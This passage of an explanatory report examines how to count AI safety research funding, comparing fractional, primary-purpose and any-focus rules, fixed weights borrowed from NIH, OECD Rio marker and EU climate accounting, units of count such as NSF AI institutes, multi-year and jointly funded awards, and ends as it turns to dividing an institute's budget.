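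One way to check abstracts is to compare them with what the projects went on to publish. *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* did this for 400 grants in AI and cancer immunology. The study matched each abstract to a later paper and used a language model to score the language of both on scales from 1 to 10. When a grant had led to several papers, the study kept only the most cited one, which made the comparison consistent but didn't represent everything the grant produced. A safety tally would need all of an award's papers, because the most cited paper from the vision award would probably be about the accurate model, regardless of the failures team's work.

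Papers alone can't establish a grant's safety share, because they appear years after the money is committed and researchers may credit one paper to several awards. When they do, MRC credits each grant equally, so several thousand publications appear more than once in its grant-level analysis. Still, checking the papers from 20 or 30 finished awards would help show whether the shares estimated from abstracts are too high or too low.

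### How often do coders agree?

In most published tests of whether coders agree, the coders assign each award to a category instead of estimating a percentage. Researchers often report the agreement as kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

People can agree very closely when the topic is concrete. For *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, two reviewers independently decided which grants from 2015 concerned blood clots in the veins, and their kappa was 0.95. Adding a language model as a third rater lowered the kappa to 0.71. If that figure is roughly the average of the three pairwise kappas, the model's kappa with each human was about 0.6. The researchers described 0.71 as good agreement and used the model to classify ten years of grants.

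People agree less when classifying AI research. For *When AI Meets Science* (2026), coders read abstracts of scientific papers and judged whether the methods were AI. They agreed 75.4 percent of the time. They were coding papers, not grants, and they worked fast. The plan assumed 40 seconds per abstract, compared with 12 minutes for a British health award. More time would probably have helped. But whether a paper uses AI is an easier question than what fraction of a project is about AI safety, so a disagreement rate of about one in four is not encouraging.

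*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* comes closest to the problem of mixed awards. It used GPT-4 to classify education proposals as theoretical, practical or "balanced," meaning that they explicitly connected their theoretical and applied aims. GPT-4 matched the final human label for 522 of the 600 proposals in a validation sample (87 percent, kappa 0.80). Agreement was lowest for balanced proposals, some of which GPT-4 labeled as purely theoretical or purely practical.

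We can roughly convert this disagreement into an error in the safety share by treating the two pure categories as shares of 0 and 1 and the balanced category as 0.5. If the 13 percent of cases with disagreement are each off by one step, the typical error (the root mean square) is √(0.13 × 0.5²), or about 0.18. The true error for AI safety could well be higher, because mixed awards aren't all 50 percent safety and the education study defined its categories quite carefully.

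The low agreement on balanced proposals suggests that the estimates may also be biased. A model that tends to classify mixed awards as all safety or all other research will estimate safety shares too close to 0 or 1. If safety is usually the smaller part of a mixed award, most of these errors will be toward 0, and the estimated total will be too low.

Better categories can reduce disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists used specific research directions instead of a simple "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy" label, partly because it hoped readers would agree more often. Carter and colleagues also note that coders vary even after training, and that coding awards more than once partly corrects for this.

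To measure how much readers disagree, two people can estimate the safety share of the same 50 awards. If their errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the differences between their estimates will be about 1.4 times the standard deviation of one reader's errors. A standard deviation of 0.28 in the differences would suggest one of 0.2 for each reader's errors. This test can't detect a mistake that both readers make, such as believing the same promotional sentence.

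### How errors add up

Errors in individual shares may sound too large for the total to be of any use, but many of them cancel. Suppose a tally contains 50 mixed-purpose awards of $1M each, and the typical error in each share is 0.2, or $200,000. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the typical error in the total is

√50 × 0.2 × $1M ≈ $1.4M

If the true total is $20M, that is an error of 7 percent. The errors could add up to $10M only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction.

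Readers who share a bias err in the same direction, so their errors add up. If every share is 0.1 too high, the total for the 50 awards is $5M too high, even though the bias is only half the typical random error for a single award. Adding more awards increases the error from bias in dollars and doesn't reduce it as a percentage. With 200 awards, that error grows to $20M, while the random error only doubles to $2.8M.

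Large awards also limit how much the errors can cancel. An error of 0.2 on a single $20M award moves the total by $4M, almost three times the $1.4M random error from the 50 small awards combined. Including the large award raises the overall random error to √(1.4² + 4²), or about $4.2M.

A second reader's time is therefore better spent on the $20M award than on the 50 small ones. If a second reader independently estimates the safety share of the $20M award and the tally-maker averages the two figures, the typical error on that award falls from $4M to $2.8M, and the overall error falls to about $3.2M. At the British pace, this takes 12 minutes. Having a second reader go through all 50 small awards instead would take ten hours and reduce the overall error only to $4.1M. For a $20M award, it might also be worth emailing the lead researcher to ask how many people work on each part.

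Adding a second reader won't remove bias if both readers rely on the same abstracts, and switching to a language model may only replace one bias with another. It is more useful to obtain full budgets or staffing plans for a small random sample of awards, compare them with the abstract-based shares, and adjust the shares of the remaining awards by the average difference. But the sample can't be too small. With ten awards and a typical error of 0.2, the average difference would be uncertain by about 0.06, or $3M across the 50 awards.

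### False precision

Critics of fractional counting can object that nobody knows whether the vision award is 24 or 32 percent safety, so a total of $20.37M looks more exact than it is when the inputs were guesses from abstracts. They can add that whole-award counting is at least obviously crude.

The objection is right about presentation, but a share of 0 or 1 is also an estimate. For the vision award, both are more extreme than "about 30 percent," and both are known to be false. When an award's true share is between 0.2 and 0.8, the primary-purpose rule is off by more than 0.2 even when applied correctly, so it is less accurate than a typical estimate from the readers assumed above.

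How much readers' estimates improve on the primary-purpose rule depends on the portfolio. If the 50 awards have true safety shares spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rule's total has a typical error of about $2.0M, against $1.4M for the readers' estimates, which is a modest improvement for many hours of work. If every award is 40 percent safety, the rule gives a total of zero when the true figure is $20M, while the readers' total would still typically be within $1.4M.

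Fractional counting can do worse than the primary-purpose rule when shares are very small. Suppose all 50 awards are 5 percent safety, for a true total of $2.5M. Estimates can be far too high but can't go below zero, so the errors no longer cancel. If readers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and they record any negative guess as zero, their average estimate is about 11 percent and the total is $5.4M. The primary-purpose rule would give zero, which is slightly closer to the truth. In practice, readers probably make smaller errors on such awards, since it's easy to see that one small task in a large project is well below 40 percent. But anyone tallying many such awards should be wary of giving out 10 percent shares as a courtesy.

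If readers rounded every estimated share to the nearest quarter, that would answer most of the complaint about precision with little loss of accuracy. The typical error per award would rise only from 0.20 to about 0.21, and the error in the 50-award total from $1.4M to $1.5M. The largest awards are again the exception and need a finer estimate, because rounding can move a $20M award by up to $2.5M. The total should then appear as "about $20M, give or take $3M," with a note that the range covers random error but not a bias that all the readers share.

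## What happens when governments fix the shares by rule?

A funder can fix the shares in advance instead of estimating one for each award. The NIH, foreign aid donors and the European Union all do this, with different rules. They track spending on diseases and climate change rather than AI safety, but many of their awards also serve several aims.

### Full counting at NIH

NIH reports its annual spending on hundreds of diseases and research areas through its Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization (RCDC) system. It counts each project's full funding in every category the project fits. In NIH's hypothetical example, a project on depression in older men with diabetes would count in full under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1M, it would add $4M to the combined total of the categories.

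The category totals don't add up to the NIH budget because many projects are counted more than once and others fit no category. The repeat counting arises partly because some categories sit inside others, as breast cancer does inside cancer.

NIH's rule is stricter than the any-focus rule, because a project that is only slightly related to a category doesn't count toward it. NIH's *Reasons the Reported Funding Levels … Might Change* (2009) gives an invented example, a genetics study with three aims, two of which use mouse stem cells and one of which uses a biotechnology. Some NIH institutes used to prorate their awards, and one of them might have called this study 100 percent genetics, 66 percent stem cell research and 33 percent biotechnology. RCDC would count it as 100 percent genetics, 100 percent stem cell research and nothing for biotechnology. (The old percentages add up to 199, so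 prorating didn't prevent double counting either.)

NIH stopped prorating because the description of a study's aims doesn't show how the investigator spends the money. That is a good argument against splitting an award equally among its aims, but a weaker one for counting the full award in each category. NIH presents each category's total as the amount it spent there, so a share of 100 percent is as much a guess about spending as 66 percent.

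### What changed when NIH replaced its old method

Before fiscal year 2008, each NIH institute classified its awards in its own way. When RCDC replaced these methods, NIH published the 2007 totals under both the old and new methods in *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2009). The table shows five of the 215 categories.

| Category | 2007, old method | 2007, RCDC | Change | 2008, RCDC |
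|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | $9,814M | $5,344M | −46% | $5,179M |
| Alzheimer's disease | $645M | $411M | −36% | $412M |
| Cancer | $5,643M | $5,549M | −2% | $5,570M |
| Genetics | $4,878M | $7,000M | +44% | $6,872M |
| Stem cell research | $657M | $968M | +47% | $938M |

Replacing partial shares with full ones could not have lowered any total by itself, but NIH also dropped the slightly related projects, began classifying the parts of large grants separately, and wrote new definitions for every category. Its experts defined genetics broadly and biotechnology narrowly, which probably explains much of the change in both. NIH lists eight possible reasons for the differences, so the table can't show how much full counting alone would have changed the totals.

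Comparing figures across the two methods would be misleading. Someone who compared the 2007 figure for stem cell research under the old method with the 2008 figure under RCDC would see growth of 43 percent, although funding fell by 3 percent when RCDC was used for both years. For Alzheimer's disease, the same mistake would show a 36 percent cut when funding was flat.

NIH avoided this problem by recalculating an old year, and it recalculated earlier figures again when it changed its method for fiscal year 2025 to reduce double counting across certain funding sources. NIH (2026) gives recalculated 2023 and 2024 figures for any category that the change moved by 2 percent or more. Anyone who changes the counting rule in an AI safety tally should also recalculate at least one earlier year.

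### Four weights for the same label

Aid donors use the Rio markers, the OECD's labels for aid that supports the UN's environmental conventions. These include the climate labels described earlier, "principal" for a main aim and "significant" for a secondary one. According to an OECD handbook (2026), an aim is principal if the donor would not have funded the activity without it, while very minor additions, such as greening a school's roof during a renovation, are more likely to count as "not targeted."

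The markers have no percentages and apply to an activity's full value. The OECD considers them descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. The same database lets donors divide an activity among up to ten economic sectors, with shares that add up to 100 percent, but doesn't let them assign shares to the markers.

Donors also have to tell the United Nations how much climate finance they provide, so most of them convert the markers into amounts of money. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Climate Change Rio marker data* (2024) describes how 30 donors did this for 2021 and 2022. Twenty of them mainly used fixed weights. Nineteen of those 20 counted principal activities in full and Switzerland counted them at 85 percent, but they used different weights for significant activities.

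| Weight for "significant" | Donors |
|---|---|
| 30% | Canada, New Zealand |
| 40% | European Union, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden |
| 50% | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland |
| 100% | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia |

A $10M project with a significant (secondary) climate aim would therefore count as $3M if Canada paid for it and $10M if Poland did. Donors also disagree about projects that have two such aims, cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. Japan counts 50 percent of such a project, while Germany counts all of it.

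The survey also gives some evidence about which weight is most accurate, because a few donors estimate the climate share of each activity. France's development agency estimates this share first, then marks the activity as significant if it is from 5 percent to just under 50 percent, and as principal if it is higher. The most common share for France's significant activities was 22 percent for adaptation and 23 percent for cutting emissions. Finland's most common shares were 20 and 10 percent, and Belgium's were between 10 and 30 percent. The Netherlands normally uses 40 percent, but when it assessed a few of its larger programs individually, it gave them between 1 and 27 percent.

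These figures suggest, but don't prove, that weights of 40 and 50 percent are too high. They are the most common values, not averages weighted by money, and they come from donors' own judgments rather than audited accounts. France's figures for significant activities are also below 50 percent by definition. Still, none of the typical values for significant activities is more than slightly above the lowest fixed weight, and most are well below it. Counting principal activities in full may also be too generous, since France's most common shares for them were 86 and 92 percent.

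### The European Union's 40 percent

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adapted the Rio markers for the whole EU budget. It counts spending at 100 percent if it expects the spending to contribute a lot to climate goals, 40 percent if it expects a moderate contribution and 0 percent if it expects little or none. The EU had promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1 percent.

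The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) found that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion, a third of the reported amount. This left about €144 billion, or 13 percent of the budget. The auditors described their figures as indicative because of the limits of the data.

They kept the three coefficients but changed which one applied to certain types of spending. The largest corrections total €70 billion. The last column is partly inferred from the size of each correction.

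| Type of spending | Reported | Overstated by | Change in coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm payments tied to basic environmental rules | €17.5bn | €17.5bn | 40% of a fifth of the payments → 0% |
| Payments to farms in areas with natural constraints | €16.1bn | €16.1bn | 100% → 0% |
| Rural services and local development | €11.6bn | €11.6bn | 40% → 0% |
| Payments for environmental farming practices | €15.7bn | €9.4bn | 100% → 40% |
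| Rail | €15.3bn | €9.2bn | 100% → 40% |
| Organic farming | €7.5bn | €4.5bn | 100% → 40% |
| Electricity | €2.8bn | €1.7bn | 100% → 40% |

The first row shows how an arbitrary weight can produce a large number. The Commission assumed that a fifth of these farm payments made a moderate contribution to climate action, and counted 40 percent of that fifth, or 8 percent of the payments. The one-fifth figure represented the penalty farmers face for breaking the environmental rules. The auditors found that actual penalties were far lower and that many farmers got only a warning. They also argued that an 8 percent contribution should count as insignificant.

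For rural services and local development, the auditors had looked at individual projects during other audits. Their three samples contained 113 projects, of which only four had a link to climate action. Ten of the others were local roads. Even if all four linked projects had been entirely about climate, the average share would have been under 4 percent, when the Commission was using 40. (This average counts projects, not money, and the auditors hadn't chosen the samples for this purpose.)

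Most of the €72 billion therefore came from putting spending in the wrong class. The auditors did not measure the average climate share of spending that does make a moderate contribution. Their corrected total still counts 40 percent of that spending, so it would also be wrong if the true average were 20 percent.

### Fixed weights can still be inconsistent

The EU's fixed weights for climate spending didn't always treat similar projects alike. The European Court of Auditors found that rail projects counted at 100 percent under one fund and 40 percent under others. Ten air transport research projects had different weights despite similar descriptions and goals. Legislation set the weights for only some funds, so the Commission was free to change the others later. When it reassessed transport and energy projects under one fund using newer weights, the reported climate contribution of the same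 projects rose from €11 billion to €21 billion.

Other errors were unrelated to the coefficients. The Commission generally counted planned or committed money, some of which might never be spent. For one fund, it used actual spending but included €1.5 billion that came from national governments.

The Commission had already defended its method in reply to earlier audits. In 2019 the auditors recommended correcting the coefficients for rural development. The Commission accepted this only in part, arguing that the method had to stay stable during the budget period so that the figures would be predictable, consistent and transparent. It also rejected a 2016 recommendation to monitor how climate action was carried out, because this would add to member states' administrative burden.

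The cost of monitoring is a reasonable concern, particularly for small projects. The argument for stability is less convincing, because the Commission revised coefficients retroactively when it reassessed the transport and energy projects. Keeping a method stable also preserves its errors, whereas NIH recalculates earlier years, which allows corrections and keeps the trend readable.

The EU kept the same three coefficients for its pandemic recovery fund, and the European Court of Auditors raised similar concerns in *Green transition* (2024). Member states had planned about €275 billion of climate spending from the fund. According to an announcement carried by Europe Diplomatic Magazine, the auditors thought this figure could be €34.5 billion too high, or about 13 percent of the planned amount.

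### When is a fixed weight good enough?

A fixed weight is quick to apply because once someone has labeled safety as an award's secondary aim, nobody has to decide whether its share is 20 or 30 percent. Two people with the same labels will get the same total, and a reader who disagrees with the weight can recalculate the total with another one. But someone still has to judge whether safety is a secondary aim, and the EU's experience suggests that judgment can cause larger errors than the choice of weight.

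For a class of awards worth *V* in total, the error from a fixed weight *w* is

error = *V* × (*w* − *s̄*)

where *s̄* is the average true safety share, weighted by money. If the weight equals this average, the total is exactly right, even if the share is wrong for every single award. If the weight is 10 points too high, the total is too high by 10 percent of *V*, however many awards there are.

In the earlier example of 50 awards of $1M each, readers who estimated every share had a typical error of $1.4M in the total. A fixed weight would be more accurate only if it were within about 3 percentage points of the true average. If the true average were 22 percent, as for the typical French climate project, a 40 percent weight would give $20M instead of the correct $11M. But readers can also be biased, and if they all overestimated shares by 10 points, their typical error would be about $5.2M.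 A fixed weight within 10 points of the true average would then be at least as accurate and take much less time.

Fixed weights also hide changes within awards. If a funder raised the safety share of its mixed awards from 10 to 30 percent, the counted safety total would stay the same. With a 40 percent weight, a $5M proposal with one stray sentence about safety would still add $2M to that total, compared with $5M under the any-focus rule.

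Fixed shares also cause problems with large awards. Award C, the $20M award with a 10 percent safety share, would count as $8M instead of $2M. The Dutch practice of assessing some larger programs individually is a sensible fix, and it takes little extra work because there are few such programs.

### What would justify 40 percent for AI safety?

The climate systems can't justify a 40 percent weight for AI safety. Donors chose several weights for the same climate label, and there is no particular reason to expect the average safety share in AI research to match any of them. To justify 40 percent, someone would have to measure how much of the money in mixed AI awards goes to safety.

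Estimating the average safety share would mean taking a random sample of awards labeled as having safety as a secondary aim and getting their budgets or staffing plans. The people who label the sample should follow the same instructions as those who label the full list, so that the average reflects labeling mistakes. If an award is labeled as partly about safety but its budget shows no safety work, it should stay in the sample with a share of zero. It would also help to check some awards labeled as having no safety aim, because a fixed weight can't recover safety work that the labels miss.

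The average safety share has to be weighted by money. Suppose 90 awards of $1M each are 40 percent safety and ten awards of $20M each are 10 percent safety. Safety gets $56M of the $290M, or 19 percent, but a 40 percent weight would count $116M. The simple average of the awards' shares is 37 percent, which would make the 40 percent weight seem about right.

If safety shares have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the awards are the same size, a sample of about 60 awards would be enough to estimate the average share to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. If award sizes vary as much as in the earlier sampling example, it would take about 120, though assessing the largest awards separately would reduce this number. If the average turned out to be 40 percent for university grants and 15 percent for company contracts, each group would need its own weight. Someone should also repeat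 the estimate every few years, since the average could change as funders' priorities do.

Budgets still won't determine how to split joint costs, so whoever sets the weight should also publish the convention used to split them.

Awards with safety as their main aim need the same check. If 80 percent of their money goes to safety, counting them in full overstates safety funding, and no weight for awards with safety as a secondary aim can properly correct that error.

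Until someone collects this evidence, a tally-maker can calculate the total with several weights to see whether the choice matters. In the Federation of American Scientists' count, if 12.5 percent of AI funds go to work with trustworthy AI as its primary focus and 5.5 percent to work with it as a secondary or tertiary focus, trustworthy AI would receive about 13 percent of AI funds when the second share is weighted at 10 percent and about 15 percent when it is weighted at 50 percent. That gap is smaller than the sampling error, so measuring the weight precisely isn't worth the time for that portfolio. It would be much more useful for a funder whose safety work is mostly inside large awards like C.

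## Should a tally count grants, programs or centers?

A counting rule or a fixed weight can apply to single grants, funding programs or research centers. At NSF, the choice seems to make a large difference. When the Federation of American Scientists read individual grants, it put awards mainly about trustworthy AI at 10 to 15 percent of the computing directorate's AI funding. It also estimated that NSF's dedicated programs, such as Fairness in Artificial Intelligence and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, came to about $20M a year, or 2.5 percent of the nearly $800M for AI research.

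These percentages aren't fully comparable, because the $800M covers all of NSF and the grant count covers only the computing directorate. Comparing dollars narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The directorate planned to spend $342M on AI in 2024, and 10 to 15 percent of that is $34M to $51M. Much of the difference is presumably research funded through general programs. For example, a professor who studies robustness can get a grant from an ordinary machine learning program, which a count of dedicated programs would miss.

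### Seven institutes, three units

The choice of unit matters more when the money comes in large blocks, as with NSF's National AI Research Institutes, which are partnerships of universities and other organizations. In 2023 NSF announced $140M for seven new institutes. Only the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, came under the theme "Trustworthy AI." Two of the other six work on education. The rest work on cybersecurity, farming and climate, the links between AI and brain science, and decisions in disasters and public health.

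NSF's call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, offered $16M to $20M per institute over four to five years. Seven awards at the top of that range come to exactly $140M, so the calculations below use $20M for each.

The law behind the National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes program does not require every institute to work on safety, so some may not. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) describes the law as requiring the institutes to address the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of AI research. But under the statute, in GovInfo's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, a component on those implications is mandatory only for institutes that focus on an economic or social sector, such as health or agriculture. This leaves out institutes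 that focus on a cross-cutting challenge, such as trustworthiness or foundational science.

Four of the seven institutes clearly serve a sector, with two in education, one in cybersecurity and one in farming. The institute for decisions in disasters and public health probably does too. The brain science institute looks more like foundational science. That leaves five institutes with a required component, plus TRAILS.

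Suppose that everything in TRAILS and in the required components counts as safety research, and that each component is a separate project that takes 5 percent of its institute's budget, or $1M. The 5 percent is invented, since the law sets no minimum.

| Unit of count | Any-focus rule | Primary-purpose rule | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | $140M | $0 | $25M |
| Each institute | $120M | $20M | $25M |
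| Each project | $25M | $25M | $25M |

The fractional total is the same in every row because a center's safety money is the sum of its projects' safety money. But in practice, someone who classifies the whole program would have to know that its safety share is 18 percent, which would be very hard to learn without looking inside the institutes.

Counting in smaller units can only lower the any-focus total or leave it unchanged, because splitting a center removes any parts with no safety work and adds nothing. It can raise or lower the primary-purpose total. Counting by project raised that total for award C when the safety work was in its own project, but would lower it from $20M to $12M for a $20M center with 60 percent of its money in safety projects.

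For this round, counting only TRAILS is a decent shortcut if the required components are small. If they made up 1 percent of each budget, the true total would be $21M. If they made up 20 percent, it would be $40M, and the shortcut would miss half the safety money. The shortcut also counts all of TRAILS as safety research, which is doubtful under a narrow definition because the institute also studies governance and public participation.

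### Reading the descriptions of all 25 institutes

The National Science and Technology Council lists 25 institutes launched from 2020 to 2023. NSF and its partners had put close to half a billion dollars into them by the 2023 announcement, or about $20M per institute.

The theme of one institute, TRAILS, is trustworthy AI. The University of Oklahoma's institute for AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography also has "trustworthy" in its name. According to their descriptions, seven of the 25 institutes, including these two, aim for AI or AI-based systems that are safe, reliable, robust, trustworthy or similar. For example, the University of Washington's institute works on "safe, real-time learning and control" of complex systems. At $20M per institute, the total could therefore be $20M, $40M or $140M. Someone who relied on the Council's paraphrase of the law could count all $500M.

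The Oklahoma institute's name isn't enough to decide whether to count it. In its description, the Council treats trustworthiness as "accuracy and reliability," and a more accurate weather model isn't safety research under most definitions. Counting the whole institute would probably include a lot of ordinary forecasting work, but excluding it would omit its research on how AI algorithms turn raw data into predictions, which sounds much like interpretability.

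### Why not always count projects?

Counting by project would avoid most of these problems, but it is rarely possible from public records. TRAILS announced just over $515,000 for five projects in its fourth round of seed funding, with grants from $40,000 to $160,000. That is less than 3 percent of its $20M award, and four rounds of that size would make up only about a tenth. The rest pays for researchers, students and teaching at four universities, and much of that has no separate public award.

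The seed projects are still useful to read about. One measures how people express trust in AI, and another helps local governments deal with AI policy. Someone who counts only technical research would probably exclude the local government project, but couldn't tell from the institute's name that it existed. The $20M presumably includes the $515,000 already, so adding them would count that money twice.

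A sensible compromise is to choose the unit separately for each program. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems can be one line in a tally, because its call for proposals excluded work that improves safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard tasks. Examining each of its grants would probably change the total little. The institutes program needs to be split at least into individual institutes.

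Mixing units makes it easier to count the same award twice. TRAILS, for example, is part of the institutes program and also has an entry in NSF's award database, where a keyword search might find it. Keeping a list of award numbers (TRAILS is 2229885) catches most such duplicates.

### Training centers, a standards institute and general funds

In 2022, UK Research and Innovation, a large public research funder, announced £117M for Centres for Doctoral Training in AI. It planned to support 10 to 15 centers, each with at least 50 PhD students. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one priority among several, along with health, agriculture, defense and the creative industries.

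A tally that counts the training centers as one program adds £117M under the any-focus rule and nothing under the primary-purpose rule. Counting each center separately adds about £8M to £12M for each one devoted to trustworthy AI, but it could miss a health center student's thesis on why diagnostic models fail. Counting theses would be the most exact method. If each center had exactly 50 students, the average student would account for £156,000 to £234,000. But this method can't work at the time of the announcement because the students haven't chosen their topics yet.

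The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reportedly has a $55M AI budget line for fiscal year 2026, including $10M for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Counting the whole line gives a total 5.5 times as large as counting only the center. The other $45M may also include safety work, such as developing ways to measure whether systems are reliable. Anyone who uses the $10M figure should check the appropriations text, because "up to $10M" would make it a ceiling and "not less than $10M" would make it a floor.

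A tally can also use private funders as its units. A public tally of AI safety funding in 2024 adds up nine line items to reach $111.2M. For two general funds, it counts only the AI safety grants: $13.2M of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $19.86M, and $4M of the $5.4M from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants. Counting all of both funds' grants would have added $8.1M, or 7 percent, to the total.

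The same shortcut would badly distort the tally's largest line, $63.6M from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), because that funder also pays for global health, farm animal welfare and much else. In its first years it gave away about $2.8 billion, of which about $336M went to AI safety. If the tally counted whole funders, it would include all $2.8 billion under the any-focus rule and none of it under the primary-purpose rule.

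Counting a general fund's grants individually doesn't remove every mixed award, since a grant may support an organization with several aims. But the remaining errors are much smaller, because each grant is a small part of the fund.

### A five-year award in a one-year tally

Most published totals are for a single year, while an institute award lasts five. TRAILS began on June 1, 2023, near the end of the federal fiscal year. A tally for fiscal year 2023 could include any of these amounts:

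| What the tally-maker records | Amount |
|---|---|
| The full award, at its ceiling | $20M |
| One-fifth of the ceiling | $4M |
| NSF's initial commitment | $2.25M |
| The ceiling spread by month, June to September | $1.3M |

All four figures describe the same award and can be reached without error, yet the largest is 15 times the smallest.

TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* describes the funding for each institute as "up to" $20M over five years. If all seven had received the minimum in the call for proposals, the round would have totaled $112M instead of $140M.

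Money committed is a better basis than a ceiling, but the amount can be hard to establish. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a page on a site that compiles federal award records, gives $17,190,049 as the total committed by September 2025, but a budget table on the same page gives $7,626,273. The University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* also gives the smaller number, as the amount awarded to date out of $20M. The smaller number may be older. Everybody would agree to include this institute, but the $9.6M difference will remain unresolved until someone checks NSF's own record.

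Agencies also commit money in lumps, which can look like a change in policy. The National Science and Technology Council estimates that federal agencies put $118.5M into the AI institutes in 2023 and $69M in 2024, a fall of 42 percent. The Department of Agriculture funds five of the institutes, and the Council's table lists $8M for each in 2023, or $40M in all. In 2024 two of them were to get $4M each and the other three nothing, which accounts for $32M of the $49.5M fall. The three institutes with no new money in 2024 presumably kept working that year.

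Booking the whole award at once makes sense for tracking what a funder decided in a given year, while spreading it over five years is better for estimating how much research is going on. The total is the same either way. The method also has to match the denominator. If someone books all $20M of TRAILS in one year and divides by NSF's $800M of annual AI spending, TRAILS appears to be 2.5 percent of the budget. Spread over five years, it is 0.5 percent.

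For private money, the number of years over which to spread a gift is sometimes a guess. One early estimate for 2024 put the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes AI safety grants, at $30M. That figure is a $600M gift of cryptocurrency, assumed to bring in $300M when sold, spread over ten years. The $111.2M tally instead counted $5M, the sum of the grant programs the institute had announced. The early estimate measures what the institute might be able to afford, so it doesn't belong in the same column as grants.

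### Money from two funders

When funders share the cost of a program, each may report it. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was a $20M program for 2023 and 2024, and $5M of that came from Open Philanthropy. A tally that adds Open Philanthropy's $5M to the program's $20M counts $25M of spending, although researchers received at most $20M.

A tally can record the $20M program consistently in two ways. A tally by original payer lists $15M under NSF and $5M under Open Philanthropy. A tally by program lists the full $20M once and subtracts the $5M from Open Philanthropy's total. Both methods count $20M, but mixing them can count the $5M twice or omit it.

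The 2024 tally may contain some double counting of this kind, because it lists Open Philanthropy, the NSF program and the Long-Term Future Fund separately. Open Philanthropy provided about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. If that was still true in 2024, and if half of the $5M for NSF belongs to that year, the overlap would be about $1.6M for the fund plus $2.5M for NSF, or less than 4 percent of the $111.2M total. The overlap could also be zero for 2024, because Open Philanthropy may have recorded its gifts in an earlier year. The duplicate would then appear only in a total covering several years.

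The AI institutes have more partners, and the announcements don't always give each partner's contribution. NSF and NIST jointly fund TRAILS. NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM fund the cybersecurity institute, while the Department of Agriculture funds the 2023 farming institute without NSF. A tally of all federal spending should therefore include the farming institute's $20M but exclude IBM's contribution, and a tally of NSF spending should exclude both. In the next round, Capital One and Intel joined the federal investment, according to Campus Technology's *NSF Invests $100 Million in National AI Research Institutes* (2025).

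Joint funding is easy to correct for when the funders state their shares. In a later call for institutes, NSF planned to fund up to two jointly with the Simons Foundation, with up to $20M from each funder. If a tally lists the two institutes at the full $40M, subtracting the foundation's $20M leaves NSF's share. When the shares aren't stated, it is safer to count each institute once under the program than to divide it among funders.

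NIST's part of the TRAILS award could also be counted twice. This would happen if a tally included both the full award and NIST's whole AI budget line, and NIST paid its part from that line.

Different press releases can also announce the same institute. One of the seven institutes in the 2023 announcement, the AI Institute for Exceptional Education, had already been announced that January. A tally built from news items could easily count its $20M twice.

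### Recording only whether a program exists

Some comparisons record whether funding exists rather than how much there is. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 130 yes-or-no items, using public information up to August 31, 2026. One item is whether the government has dedicated funding or a funding program for AI safety research.

This approach is useful when countries publish different kinds of budgets, because nobody has to estimate a safety share, convert currencies or decide how to book a five-year award. Counting a jointly funded program twice doesn't change the result, since the answer is only yes or no. A reader can check the result by looking for a single funding announcement.

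However, a yes-or-no answer doesn't measure scale. The US would get the same "yes" for dedicated programs worth $20M a year as for programs worth $200,000, and would still get it if NSF cut them by 90 percent. A country that supports plenty of safety research through general grants could get a "no." The World Internet Conference also cautions that "no" means only that its researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

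The published grades are even harder to use as evidence about money. The funding item is one part of a grade for safety research capacity, which runs from S (the highest) to D. A country can get an A without dedicated funding if it has a national safety research body, an official risk framework and a recent official report. A country with dedicated funding and nothing else on the list gets a D. Nearly half of the 24 countries received an S or an A, but readers can't tell from the grades how many of them fund safety research.

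Anyone counting programs still has to classify the mixed ones, such as £117M for doctoral training with trustworthy AI as one of its priorities. Counting it as "dedicated" safety funding treats it the same as a program that funds only safety, but excluding it leaves out every safety thesis it will fund.

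## How can the budget of an institute with several aims be divided?

A project grant comes with an abstract, and often a work plan, that can be used to divide the money between research areas. Core funding, the general grant that keeps an institute running, usually has neither. The funder supports the institute as a whole, and managers decide later what the researchers will work on.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gets much of its money this way. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), in May 2024 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, awarded it £100M over five years, starting at £18M a year and rising to £22M. The grant pays for core operating costs, including rent for space in the British Library's London building. The accounts list no projects under the grant, so readers can't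 use them to identify safety aims.

Researchers also move between topics. In the year to March 2025, the institute reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them to concentrate on defense, the environment and health. A list of staff and topics from the start of that year could give a very different split from one made at the end. Everyone also shares offices, IT, a finance team and lawyers. These support costs came to £8.9M, 15 percent of the institute's £58.1M total spending.

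Dividing the budget of an institute with several aims requires a measurable proxy for its spending on each aim. The realistic options are staff time, the number of research groups, publications and internal program budgets.

### Staff time

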